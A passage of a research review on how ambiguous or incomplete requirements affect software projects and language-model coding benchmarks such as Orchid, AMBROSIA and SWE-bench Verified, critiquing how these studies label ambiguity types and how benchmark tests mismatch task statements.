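Ribeiro showed each project's chief requirements engineer the ambiguities likely to do the most harm. The engineers had not known about them. They reported that everyone on their teams had settled on the same reading without noticing another, and they didn't believe that any of the ambiguities had caused problems in the software. Ribeiro concluded that these three projects would have spent least by not looking for persistent ambiguities.

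Ribeiro and Berry (2020) conclude in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* that a serious requirements process is enough to make everyone on a project resolve every ambiguity the same way. Three projects are too few to support such a general claim, which the thesis had limited to these teams and projects. The test was also weak, because the judge in each case was the person responsible for the document, and nobody checked a list of defects.

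A team's agreement on what a requirement means doesn't guarantee that they have read it correctly, as the water tank's pumps showed. A chief engineer who shares the team's reading can't tell whether the customer had another one in mind.

A root-cause analysis misses the same defects, because it starts from those that testers reported. When developers and testers misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, the program passes its tests and testers log no defect. Only the customer can discover the mistake, perhaps years later.

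### Wrong readings during modelling

The five kinds of ambiguity Ribeiro looked for are all linguistic. Kamsties counted 4 linguistic and 54 requirements-specific ambiguities in one document, which suggests that a search for linguistic ambiguity alone may miss most ambiguities, at least in technical fields. De Bruijn and Dekkers' checklist was also limited to the linguistic types, though their panel could notice any difference in interpretation.

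Kamsties and colleagues also measured how often people misread ambiguities. Students at two German universities translated a requirements document into a more formal model of the system, which required them to choose one interpretation wherever the text allowed several. They noticed 9% of the ambiguities. Other students inspected documents using a checklist and step-by-step instructions. A team of three, working for a total of 4.5 hours, found 18% of the ambiguities with general instructions and 25% with instructions written for that kind of system.

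The students who built models interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly. Kamsties and colleagues mention this figure as a reason not to look for every ambiguity, but the students may have misinterpreted as many as 28%. In a document with 58 ambiguities, that would be up to 16 mistakes. These are hard to catch afterwards, because a formal model looks precise and customers often can't read it.

The 28% figure doesn't contradict the 1 in 40 and the 3 in 100, because it is a share of ambiguities and they are shares of defects. The students also had no customer to ask, and nobody reviewed or tested their models before the researchers counted the mistakes.

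### What practitioners report

People who work with requirements describe a more serious problem than the defect counts suggest. The largest source is Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering, a survey that researchers repeat every two years. In *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, Wagner (2016) reports that incomplete and inconsistent requirements were among the important problems at the 30 German companies that answered the first round. In a later report with the same main title, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed answers from 228 companies in ten countries about 21 problems and their causes and effects.

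The German answers are consistent with the Dutch root-cause analysis, where missing requirements outnumbered ambiguous ones. *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?* (2017), which combines two empirical studies, similarly concludes that faults in a specification's content, such as missing information, generally matter for later engineering work, while the effect of faulty wording is harder to determine. Negative sentences, for example, did not measurably affect the work, although participants left out negatively worded requirements considerably more often.

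Many guides advise against the passive voice because a requirement like "The record shall be deleted" doesn't specify who deletes the record. According to *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024), only two earlier publications had examined whether the passive causes problems in practice. One found that it generally doesn't, because neighbouring text often supplies the missing information.

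At MBDA Italy, part of a European defence company, ambiguity ranks much higher. Gentili and Falessi (2025), in *Practitioners' perceptions on requirements smells*, first interviewed ten experienced staff. Eight put ambiguity among the three most severe kinds of fault, as many as chose unverifiable requirements, and seven put it among the three most frequent. Gentili and Falessi then surveyed the company's 122 software staff and received 58 usable answers. Each respondent divided 100 points among ten kinds of fault, once for severity and once for frequency. Ambiguity scored significantly higher than all nine other faults for frequency, and significantly higher than all but unverifiable requirements for severity.

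These rankings come from one company in a safety-critical field, and 95% of respondents agreed that the severity of the same fault varies between fields. The survey's ambiguity category also includes requirements that are merely hard to understand, but vague terms may fall under another heading. One interviewee described a calculation that had to run "fast" and with high priority, with no limit in seconds. The software could pass its tests and then malfunction in service, because the tests had assumed a different limit. The interviewee called this a problem of verifiability.

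Opinions also varied with the job. One interviewee warned that underspecifying a requirement early on can lead the architect to a design that the team later has to throw away. Another welcomed abstract requirements because they leave the project leader and technical experts free to choose the best design.

### Why surveys and defect counts differ

Both kinds of evidence can be right, because they measure different effects of ambiguity. Suppose a specification contains 100 ambiguous requirements. The developers ask about 50 of them, guess 40 correctly and guess 10 wrongly. Colleagues catch 7 of the wrong guesses in reviews, and the other 3 reach the testers, who also report 97 ordinary programming mistakes.

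A root-cause analysis might attribute 3% of a project's defects to ambiguity, while the developers remember 50 questions and seven corrections that it caused. If each took three hours, ambiguity took up 171 hours that don't appear in the defect log. De Bruijn and Dekkers' project spent a similar 180 hours on workshops to clarify the requirements.

Memory and self-interest may also inflate the survey estimates. The Dutch contractor blamed ambiguity for many of the issues, but de Bruijn and Dekkers could confirm this for only one issue in their sample. A supplier has reason to prefer blaming ambiguity because it shifts part of the blame to the customer. MBDA staff may have a milder form of the same bias if other people write the requirements they work from.

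A substantial share of ambiguities can cause defects even if those defects are a small share of the total. The table gives a rough estimate of the share of ambiguities that caused defects in the two projects with defect counts, assuming that the samples were representative and that each defect came from a different requirement.

| | De Bruijn and Dekkers | Philippo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 279 | 205 |
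| Share that the reviewers found ambiguous | 65% | 39% |
| Estimated ambiguous requirements | 180 | 80 |
| Defects in the log | 109 (blocking or urgent only) | 389 |
| Share due to ambiguity | 1 in 40 | 3 in 100 |
| Estimated defects due to ambiguity | 3 | 12 |
| Defects per 100 ambiguous requirements | 2 | 15 |

Ambiguity caused almost the same share of defects in the two projects, but the chance that an ambiguous requirement led to a defect differed by a factor of nearly ten. The second measure matters more to a team deciding whether to remove ambiguities. Ribeiro cites an estimate that a defect costs at least 14 times as much to repair in testing as when the team is still writing the requirements. Clarifying an ambiguity early then pays for itself if it would otherwise cause a defect more than about 7% of the time. By this rough calculation, clarifying every ambiguity would have been worthwhile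 in the document management project but not in the failed one.

Both estimates could be several times too high or too low. They also exclude the cost of finding the ambiguities, which is considerable if a team of three finds only a quarter of them. Clarification is more likely to be worth its cost if a team limits it to requirements where a wrong guess would be expensive.

### What a few projects cannot show

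The average time needed to fix an ambiguity depends heavily on rare cases. Suppose 11 ambiguities in a project take five hours each to fix and a twelfth takes 2,000 because the team has to rebuild the database. The twelfth accounts for 97% of the total, and most small studies would not include one like it. All five projects were also ordinary enough for the researchers to get their documents, whereas a company in a lawsuit over a misread clause is unlikely to hand over its records.

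The projects provide little evidence about suppliers who work from a document alone, with nobody to ask. Philippo and colleagues' interviewees expected formal contracts and distant teams to make ambiguity more dangerous, but no study has compared such projects with ones where developers and customers share an office.

The studies also don't show which types of ambiguity do the most damage. The two root-cause analyses attribute four defects to ambiguity, but the papers describe only two of them, one caused by vagueness and one by semantic ambiguity. In the failed project, vagueness was by far the most common type and caused the only defect attributed to ambiguity. This would be expected if every type were equally harmful, but a single case is also consistent with almost any other pattern.

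Controlled experiments can compare kinds of fault more directly because all participants work from the same requirements. In *Applying bayesian data analysis for causal inference about requirements quality* (2025), 25 people from industry and universities drew models of the concepts in four requirements that contained different faults. An experiment like this can show whether a fault changes the model, but not how often the mistake would remain after customer conversations, review and testing.

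Projects could collect much of the missing evidence by recording each question that developers ask about a requirement, the answer, and whether anyone had already started building the wrong thing. Gentili and Falessi's interviews produced 12 possible measures of the harm that faulty requirements do, including the number of requests for clarification.

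## Linguistic ambiguity in code-generation tasks

The Dutch root-cause analyses attributed only four defects to ambiguity, too few to show which types do the most damage. Experiments with language models avoid this problem because researchers can create as many ambiguities as they need. They take a clearly stated programming task with hidden tests, rewrite the statement to contain one type of ambiguity, and keep the tests. If models solve the original task more often than the rewritten one, the new wording is probably responsible. This compares the types fairly only if each rewritten statement is labeled with the correct type and can still be read with its original meaning.

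### How Orchid plants four types

The largest such experiment on the classical types is Orchid, the benchmark that accompanies *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. Each of its 1,304 tasks is to write one Python function. Of these, 164 come from HumanEval, a set of short hand-written problems from 2021, and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely more on software libraries. Each task has its original statement and four rewritten ones, one each with a lexical ambiguity, a syntactic ambiguity, a semantic ambiguity and what the researchers call vagueness, for a total of 5,216 rewritten statements.

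Three copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting. The first inserted the chosen type of ambiguity. The second checked whether the type was right, whether the ambiguity would affect the program and whether the sentence sounded natural, and sent failures back to the first for up to five attempts. The third wrote out the possible readings.

People then checked the 1,312 rewritten statements for the HumanEval tasks and the first 164 BigCodeBench tasks. Each statement had to contain the intended type of ambiguity and have at least two plausible readings that would lead to different programs. Its original meaning also had to remain plausible. The checks took more than 246 hours, or about 11 minutes per statement. Nobody individually checked the other 3,904 statements, which make up three-quarters of the benchmark.

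In the tests, GPT-4, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-2.5-Coder and CodeLlama each wrote five programs for every statement. These models were released between March 2023 and January 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

### Losses by type

Rewriting a statement reduced the share of correct programs by an average of 7.22 percentage points. The table shows the median loss across the six models, which a single extreme result can't distort.

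| Part of Orchid | Tasks | Checked by hand | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | "Vagueness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | yes | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| BigCodeBench, first tasks | 164 | yes | 5.5 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| BigCodeBench, other tasks | 976 | no | 1.8 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 3.2 |

On the HumanEval tasks, "vagueness" lowered scores most for five of the six models. The exception, Claude 3.5, lost 31.1 points under syntactic ambiguity and less than 9 under every other type. On the large BigCodeBench part, semantic ambiguity lowered scores most for all six models. This is the most consistent pattern in the results, but nobody checked the statements used in that part. On the checked BigCodeBench tasks, semantic ambiguity was the worst type for four models and lexical ambiguity for the other two.

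GPT-4's results are strange. It lost between 3.7 and 12.6 points on the HumanEval tasks, depending on the type, but between 28.7 and 30.1 on the checked BigCodeBench tasks, where no other model lost more than 10.1 under any type. Its losses on the two BigCodeBench parts account for 45% of all the losses in the experiment. Without them, the average loss falls from about 7.2 points to 4.4.

Four different changes to a phrase or two are unlikely to lower one model's score by almost the same amount while affecting the others so little. GPT-4's score still fell by 28.7 to 31.1 points when the researchers counted a task as solved if any of the five programs passed. The drop should have been smaller if the model was switching between interpretations. A technical fault, such as an error in extracting GPT-4's code from its answers, would explain both results, but the researchers report no such fault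 and attribute the drop to ambiguity.

In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) deliberately degraded the statements of the 164 HumanEval problems. One of the models they tested, DeepSeek Chat, solved 12.8% of the original problems and 26.3% of the degraded ones. Many of its answers to the originals lacked the markers that show where code begins and ends, so they failed every test.

### Checking the labels

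The researchers illustrate each of Orchid's types with a HumanEval task, so people had approved all four examples.

In the lexical example, a function keeps only the strings that "contain given pattern". "Pattern" can mean a literal piece of text or a regular expression, which can describe many texts at once. The ambiguity is correctly labelled lexical, but the function is named `filter_by_substring` and its second input is named `substring`, so a careful programmer would choose the literal meaning.

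The syntactic example is "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it." According to the researchers, "it" could refer to the sorted list or the original one. Gervasi and colleagues classify an unclear pronoun as syntactic ambiguity, but the Handbook classifies it as pragmatic, a category Orchid leaves out because its researchers think it rarely appears in such short tasks. Both lists contain the same elements, so the pronoun can affect at most the order of the output. The researchers' second program is supposed to return the elements of 4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1 in no particular order, but in the standard version of Python it would return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, just like the first program.

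The sentence does have a lexical ambiguity that the researchers don't mention. "Unique elements" can mean the different values in the list (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) or the values that occur only once (2, 4, 5).

The semantic example, "remove duplicate occurrences", is the "remove duplicates" problem again, and by the identity test "duplicate" is lexically ambiguous. The original HumanEval task is to remove every number that occurs more than once, so a program that turns 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 fails, although many programmers would write that program.

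Orchid defines vagueness as the omission of necessary details, which is underspecification, and its example has no borderline cases. The example reads, "Given a positive integer n, return the product of the digits." For 3526, the answer is 3 × 5 × 2 × 6 = 180. But the original task was to multiply only the odd digits, and the correct output in the tests is still 3 × 5 = 15. A reader of the new sentence would have no reason to leave out the even digits.

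The two programs agree when every digit is odd. They also agree when every digit is even and at least one is 0, because the original task returns 0 if there are no odd digits. These cases cover 125 + 36 = 161 of the 900 three-digit numbers, so a program that does exactly what the sentence requires would give the "wrong" answer for the other 82%.

This limits what the comparison of types can show. The large losses under "vagueness" on the HumanEval tasks come partly from missing information that no reader could recover, however good their English, and don't measure the effect of words such as "fast". The figures for semantic ambiguity include at least one lexical problem, and those for syntactic ambiguity include at least one that has little to do with grammar. Four examples can't show how common such cases are among the 5,216 statements, but researchers usually print their clearest ones.

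Most of the rewritten statements can't be as bad as the one about digits. DeepSeek-V3 solved 81.2% of the original HumanEval problems and 69.8% of those with omitted details, or 86% as many. Either the statement and the function's name usually gave enough clues, or the model remembered the original problems, which had been public for years. A model that remembered the digits problem could pass its tests even though the rewritten statement leaves out the word "odd".

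### Databases in which every reading has an answer

Orchid accepts one reading of each statement, while *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) accepts several readings of questions about databases. A model receives a question in English and must write a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. Each of the 1,277 ambiguous questions has two or three correct queries, one for each reading. A question counts as ambiguous only if its readings lead to queries with different results on the database supplied with it. Saparina and Lapata used a language model to build 846 databases on which the readings would give different results, and people wrote the questions and the readings.

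The questions contain three types of ambiguity:

- Scope: "What activities does each gym offer?" could be a request for the classes that all gyms have in common or for a separate list for each gym.
- Attachment: in "Show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire", the contract could apply to both groups or only to the editors.
- Vagueness: "Who issued CD Special?" could be answered with a bank, a branch or both.

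Of the six models tested, Llama 3 70B found the largest share of the correct queries for the ambiguous questions. It was told to write a query for every reading. The table shows how many of the correct queries it found. The last column is an estimate of its score if it wrote only one query per ambiguous question, with its usual accuracy.

| Type | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | One query per question |
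|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 90.4% | 41.5% | 45% |
| Attachment | 24.0% | 12.7% | 12% |
| Vagueness | 69.4% | 35.6% | 23% |

Attachment looks like the hardest type of ambiguity, but the model also did badly on unambiguous attachment questions because their queries are complicated. Its scores on scope and attachment are close to those of a model that finds only one reading. It wrote noticeably more queries only for the vague questions, nearly all of which have three readings, and it found every reading for just 4.6% of them.

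When the model wrote a correct query for an attachment question, it applied the phrase to both nouns in 98.2% of cases. Attachment ambiguity would therefore have seemed almost harmless in a benchmark that accepted only this reading, and disastrous in one that accepted only the other. Orchid's losses also depend on whether the original meaning is the one that models prefer, and nothing suggests that this is equally likely for all four types.

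The vagueness label has changed its meaning here too. Saparina and Lapata note that many people separate vagueness from ambiguity, but they combine the two for simplicity. Their vague questions have a few distinct answers and no borderline cases. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives another example, a question about "required experience" when the database has one column for minimum years and another for preferred years. A question about "experienced" candidates would be a different problem, because it lacks a threshold.

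### How hard the rewriting hits

Wu and Fard took their three categories, ambiguity, inconsistency and incompleteness, from requirements engineering. Two software engineers edited the HumanEval problem statements by hand, introducing one fault or a combination of two, and produced 762 versions. They found it very difficult to write an ambiguity that made a question necessary, because the function's name, the worked examples or common sense usually settled the meaning. They therefore added incorrect information, for example by replacing "sort the array descendingly" with "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)". The new wording is general, because it literally allows either order, but the tests reject a program that sorts in ascending order.

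The experience of these engineers is useful evidence in itself. In a short task with examples, much linguistic ambiguity does no harm.

Wu and Fard's results, on models from 2023 and 2024, differ from those in *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced three kinds of fault into the HumanEval problem statements. Inconsistency did the least damage in Wu and Fard's experiment, where GPT-3.5 solved 65.6% of the original problems, 53.3% of the inconsistent ones, 33.8% of the ambiguous ones and 28.0% of the incomplete ones. In Larbi and colleagues' experiment, contradiction did by far the most damage, cutting GPT-4's score from 73.8% to 6.7%. Wu and Fard mostly created inconsistency by changing the worked examples to conflict with the text, and a model could ignore the examples, whereas Larbi and colleagues added conflicting demands to the text itself.

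Whether ambiguous or incomplete problem statements lowered models' scores more varied between benchmarks. Larbi and colleagues tested seven models on HumanEval and MBPP. Ambiguous statements lowered scores more for all seven models on HumanEval, while incomplete statements lowered them more for six of the seven on MBPP. However, for every model except GPT-4, the MBPP scores for the two types of statement were less than two points apart.

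Larbi and colleagues' example of an ambiguous statement replaces "triangular prism" with a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", which is more a riddle than a phrase with two meanings. They also warn that some models may have memorized the original problems, so part of any drop in performance may come from unfamiliar wording. Memorization can therefore hide the effect of ambiguity, by supplying details that the new statement lacks, or exaggerate it, by making any new wording look harmful.

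In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made coding tasks unclear by removing the goal, removing technical conditions, or replacing a precise term with a loose one such as "clean up". GPT-4o solved 89% of the tasks after clarification but 9% of the unclear versions. It solved 6.7% of tasks with loose terms, 9.8% with missing goals and 10.4% with missing conditions. These percentages match 11, 16 and 17 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the hardest and easiest types differ by six problems, which could easily be chance.

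GPT-4 lost at most 13 points on HumanEval in Orchid and 39 under Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous statements. GPT-4o lost about 80 points in ClarEval. How severely a task is rewritten evidently matters much more than the type of ambiguity. The table lists some of the deliberately introduced faults whose labels could mislead readers comparing the studies.

| Study | Label | Planted wording | Better description |
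|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarity Is Not Assumed* | syntactic | "the unique elements in it" | lexical ("unique"), or general about the order |
| *Clarity Is Not Assumed* | semantic | "duplicate occurrences" | lexical |
| *Clarity Is Not Assumed* | vagueness | "the product of the digits" | clear, but a different task |
| Saparina and Lapata | vagueness | "Who issued CD Special?" | general |
| Wu and Fard | ambiguity | "descendingly or ascendingly" | general |
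| Larbi and colleagues | ambiguity | "three-sided form stretched across a distance" | obscure |
| Li and colleagues | ambiguous terminology | "clean up" | general |

A measured loss in correctness is also a net figure, because models sometimes do better with a less detailed statement. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) analyses 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a failing program from the original statement and a correct one from a less detailed version. In Orchid, three of the six models did very slightly better with the "syntactic" statements on the checked BigCodeBench tasks.

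### Conflicting programs and false alarms

Orchid also measured how often two programs for the same statement conflict, meaning they get different verdicts on at least one test. On the HumanEval tasks, the rate for pairs of GPT-4 programs rose from 14.1% with the original statements to 28.3% with the rewritten ones. For DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 6.8% to 17.5%, and for Qwen-2.5-Coder from 5.7% to 22.1%.

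On hard tasks, though, conflicts between programs are a poor sign of ambiguity. On the checked BigCodeBench tasks, programs by different models conflicted in 51.0% of pairs for the original statements and 57.3% for the ambiguous rewrites. At these rates, if a project had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous statements, only 53% of conflicting pairs would come from ambiguous statements (57.3 / 108.3). The measure also counts two programs as consistent if they fail the same tests with different wrong answers.

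Asking the models directly whether a statement was ambiguous worked no better, since only about half of the statements they flagged had been rewritten to be ambiguous. For lexical ambiguity in the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4 flagged 78.7% of the ambiguous statements, and 55.2% of its flags were correct. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous statements, it must also have flagged about 64% of the clear ones (0.787 × 0.448 / 0.552).

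Some of the models' objections to the original statements may have been justified. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* cites a finding that 43.58% of benchmark descriptions contain an ambiguity worth repairing. In planted-ambiguity experiments, the original statements count as clear, so a model that spots a real flaw in one is penalized.

### Tests of newer models

Tests of more recent models mostly use other categories. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) evaluates ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on task descriptions with three kinds of planted fault: lexical vagueness, underspecification and syntactic noise. "Syntactic" here refers to untidy writing, not to a sentence with two possible grammatical structures.

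*ClarifyCodeBench* sorts its deliberate omissions by subject, such as units, output format or the rule for breaking ties, and lets models ask questions before they write code. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the complete tasks and 41.1% of the incomplete ones. It asked an average of 0.7 questions per task, although the tasks average 1.65 omissions. Among five other models, three asked about every missing rule for numerical precision, while none asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules. Some of these categories are probably very small, since reported rates such as 12.5%, 16.7% and 66.7% correspond to one in eight, one in six and two in three.

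GPT-5.5 seems to have the opposite weakness to the models in Orchid, asking too few questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave it the same tasks and 80 complete ones, and let it choose between asking and writing code. Of its questions, 59% were about a real omission, but it asked only 15% of the questions it needed to. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32% and Grok 4.5 asked 16%. Part of the contrast with Orchid comes from the instructions, because a model asked whether a text is ambiguous can easily find something to object to, while a model allowed to write code straight away usually does so.

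Fang and colleagues improved the results by testing whether each possible question mattered. Their method has the model write three programs for each of two plausible answers to the question, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two programs in each group agree and the two groups' results differ. With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the necessary questions, and half of its questions were on target. Comparing programs written for two stated answers is more reliable than comparing programs written for one unclear statement, because a bug in one program is less likely to be mistaken for a second reading of the requirement.

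*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) comes closest to comparing linguistic types of ambiguity for a 2026 model. It tested GPT-5.5, which could draw on its history with the same user, on requests containing six kinds of ambiguity, including words with several meanings, misleading logical structure and omitted context. The model's success rate was between 81% and 88% depending on the kind, and with 100 sessions for each, differences of that size could be due to chance. First-turn success varied more, from 24% for words with several meanings to 38% for misleading structure. But every session combined two kinds of ambiguity, so a failure caused by one also counted against the other.

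## Missing information in software-engineering and agent tasks

Experiments with planted ambiguities show which faults hurt a model, but not which faults arise when people write their own requests. Real bug reports and developers' reviews of them provide better evidence of that. Missing information causes most of the recorded problems in these tasks, and much of that information matters only because a hidden test checks for it.

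The most studied collection is SWE-bench (2023), which uses resolved issues (bug reports and change requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent, here a language model that can edit files and run commands, receives the text of an issue and the program as it was before the fix. The hidden tests come from the pull request, the developer's change that resolved the issue. Some of these tests fail before the fix and must pass afterwards, while others check that nothing else has broken.

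Neither the issue nor the tests were written for this purpose. The issue was part of a conversation between people who could ask each other questions, and the tests checked one particular fix.

### The review behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 of these problems. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the statement was underspecified, and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the problem was unfit for use, and the worst of the three ratings counted.

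By this rule, 38.3% of the problems had underspecified statements and 61.1% had unfair tests. In all, 68.3% failed the review for these or other faults. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so to form SWE-bench Verified.

The worst-rating rule raises these figures. The average reviewer would have objected to only 12.8% of the statements if no two reviewers ever objected to the same one, and to 38.3% if they always agreed. The true average lies somewhere between, and OpenAI says the filter is probably overzealous. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites a lower figure from the work on Agentless, a system for fixing bugs. Of the 300 problems inspected from SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection, 10.0% lacked information the solver needed, such as a name or an exact string.

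Most of the underspecified problems in OpenAI's review also had unfair tests. Only 68.3% of all the problems had any fault, so at least 31.1% must have had both (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3), which is about four in five of the underspecified ones. But at least 22.8% had unfair tests and an acceptable problem statement, so a developer could tell what to do and still fail.

One rejected problem concerns scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" A programmer could make the setting work or remove it. The developers instead kept it for a while and added a warning that it had no effect. The hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning, which the developers chose while discussing the pull request.

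### Six kinds of missing information

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined what information reviewers had found missing from issues. Their sample was 112 issues with a rating of 2 or 3 and a detailed written justification, about a sixth of the roughly 650 that the review counted as underspecified. Two of the researchers separately coded the first 30, compared their categories and then coded the rest. A further 50 issues required no new category. Issues had 1.65 gaps on average.

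They then measured how much each kind of gap matters. GPT-5 rewrote the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified into versions that each lacked one to three kinds of information, and an agent based on Seed OSS 36B, a mid-sized open model, attempted 700 of these versions. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% with the full issues. The researchers divided the credit for success among the six kinds of information using SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributes to a prediction. The third column of the table gives each kind's share of the credit, and the last column gives the closest category from requirements engineering.

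| Missing information | Share of the 112 issues | Share of the credit | Requirements category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information, such as the message shown in a crash | 65% | 34% | incompleteness, but about the present fault |
| Implementation details, such as which function to change | 37% | 18% | generality; underspecification if the tests check the design |
| Expected behaviour, such as the correct return value | 33% | 11% | incompleteness or underspecification |
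| External references, such as another library's documentation | 15% | 7% | incompleteness; pragmatic if the reader should know the source |
| Reproduction steps, such as the command that causes the fault | 12% | 14% | incompleteness about the inputs |
| Version or environment, such as the operating system | 3% | 16% | pragmatic, like "the current version" |

The first and third frequencies may be swapped. The paper's table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, but its text twice gives expected behaviour as the most common gap, at 65%. The text is probably right, since the paper uses these figures to argue that the most common gap is not the most harmful one. The shares of credit are also uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap.

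The mapping shows how much bug reports differ from requirements for a new system. Error information isn't a requirement. "Exporting a report crashes the program" makes the wanted behaviour clear, and a programmer who can trigger the crash will see the error message. The fault is harder to find without knowing which kind of report causes the crash, which may be why these details matter so much to an agent.

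Implementation details are an odd thing to count as missing information, because under IEEE standard 830 a specification should leave the design to the programmer. By that standard, an issue that doesn't name the function to change is correctly written. The omission causes problems if a hidden test calls the function by name, or if the agent can't find the code to change on its own.

None of the six kinds is lexical, syntactic or semantic ambiguity, and none is vagueness in the strict sense. This is weaker evidence that such problems are rare than it seems, because the researchers looked only for information absent from the issue. A reviewer's complaint about a pronoun that could refer to either of two nouns would have had no obvious place in the scheme. Still, it would be surprising if such complaints had been common and left no trace in the categories.

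Asking questions can recover much of the missing information. On 250 of the shortened issues, the agent solved 22.4% without asking anything, 35.6% after GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, and 41.6% with the full text. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions could be answered from the full issue. With a much smaller model trained to ask useful, answerable questions, the agent solved 36.8% after an average of 3.0 questions. This model asked about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also simulated the user and could see the full issue, so real users might be less helpful.

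### Faults of the statement and faults of the tests

Screening did not remove the mismatch between statements and tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second look at 138 of the 500 problems, those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

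- Narrow tests (35.5%) enforce one way of writing the solution. In an issue for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a user wants diagrams to show the types of variables. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution with any other function name fails.
- Wide tests (18.8%) check behaviour that the statement doesn't ask for. One pull request for the mathematics library sympy fixed three issues. The statement contains only the third, but the tests cover all three.
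- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, where unfair tests are likely to be more common. Still, 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and all of them had passed the 2024 review. To see that a test is too narrow, a reviewer has to think of a different correct solution, and seeing the developer's solution makes this harder. A model's failed attempts supply such alternatives.

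OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose task statements include extra requirements and the names that the tests use. It withdrew the recommendation after another audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI summarizes this as about 30%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

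This audit sorts the faults into overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, tests that check too little, and misleading prompts. According to two footnotes, the first two are new names for narrow and wide tests, respectively. OpenAI therefore attributed the sympy kind of fault to the tests in February and to the prompt in the later audit. Either name is defensible, because the fault is a mismatch between the prompt and the tests, and a team can fix it by adding to the prompt or removing a test.

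It helps to ask what the person who wanted the change would have accepted. The table applies this question to five tasks.

| Task | What the statement asks for | What the hidden test checks | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| pylint | types in diagrams | a function named `get_annotation` | test, since any name would do |
| sympy | a fix for one issue | fixes for three issues | test, if the user wanted only the one fix |
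| scikit-learn | an explanation of an ignored setting | a warning with exact wording | statement, for omitting the warning; test, for fixing its wording |
| Open Library | one space | two spaces | the two contradict each other |
| Navidrome | storage of image paths in a database | the names of images in a folder | test, for checking too little |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the Open Library case from SWE-bench Pro. Requirements engineers would call this case an inconsistency, because "one space" is unambiguous and more careful reading wouldn't help. In the Navidrome case, from an audit of passing solutions discussed below, a program passes even though it never creates the database column.

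In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) measured how often tests require details that the task statement omits. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every correct solution by a competent developer who had seen only the statement would pass the tests. A task counted as overspecified if both answers were no. On tasks that people had already judged, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones.

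It marked 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. In two-thirds of the marked Verified tasks (78 of 117), the tests accept only one of several acceptable results, such as a particular error message, order or value. For instance, one issue in the web framework Django is that a date form crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test passes only if the form returns the text "0-0-0", although returning the user's own entry would also prevent the crash. The issue's wording is general, and the test makes it underspecified by accepting fewer results than the wording allows. In the other third, the tests check how the solution was written.

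The top 30 public systems solved an average of 31% of the marked Verified tasks and 88% of the others. The gap exceeded 50 points at every level of difficulty, so difficulty alone can't explain it. Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the tests of the marked tasks, and 61% of 2,186 solutions that had failed then passed. But looser tests can also let wrong solutions through. When the model had to loosen the tests of unmarked tasks, 29% of failed solutions passed, so 61% probably overstates the share of failed solutions that were correct.

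A high score on such tasks can also come from memory. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some SWE-bench problems or their solutions, and that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of these tasks requires a setting named `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model filled this gap by recalling that a later version of Django had such a setting.

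### Goal, constraint, input and context

Researchers who study agents have built their own schemes for missing information. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, distinguish four kinds:

- Goal: what to produce. "Write the summary" doesn't specify the readers or the length.
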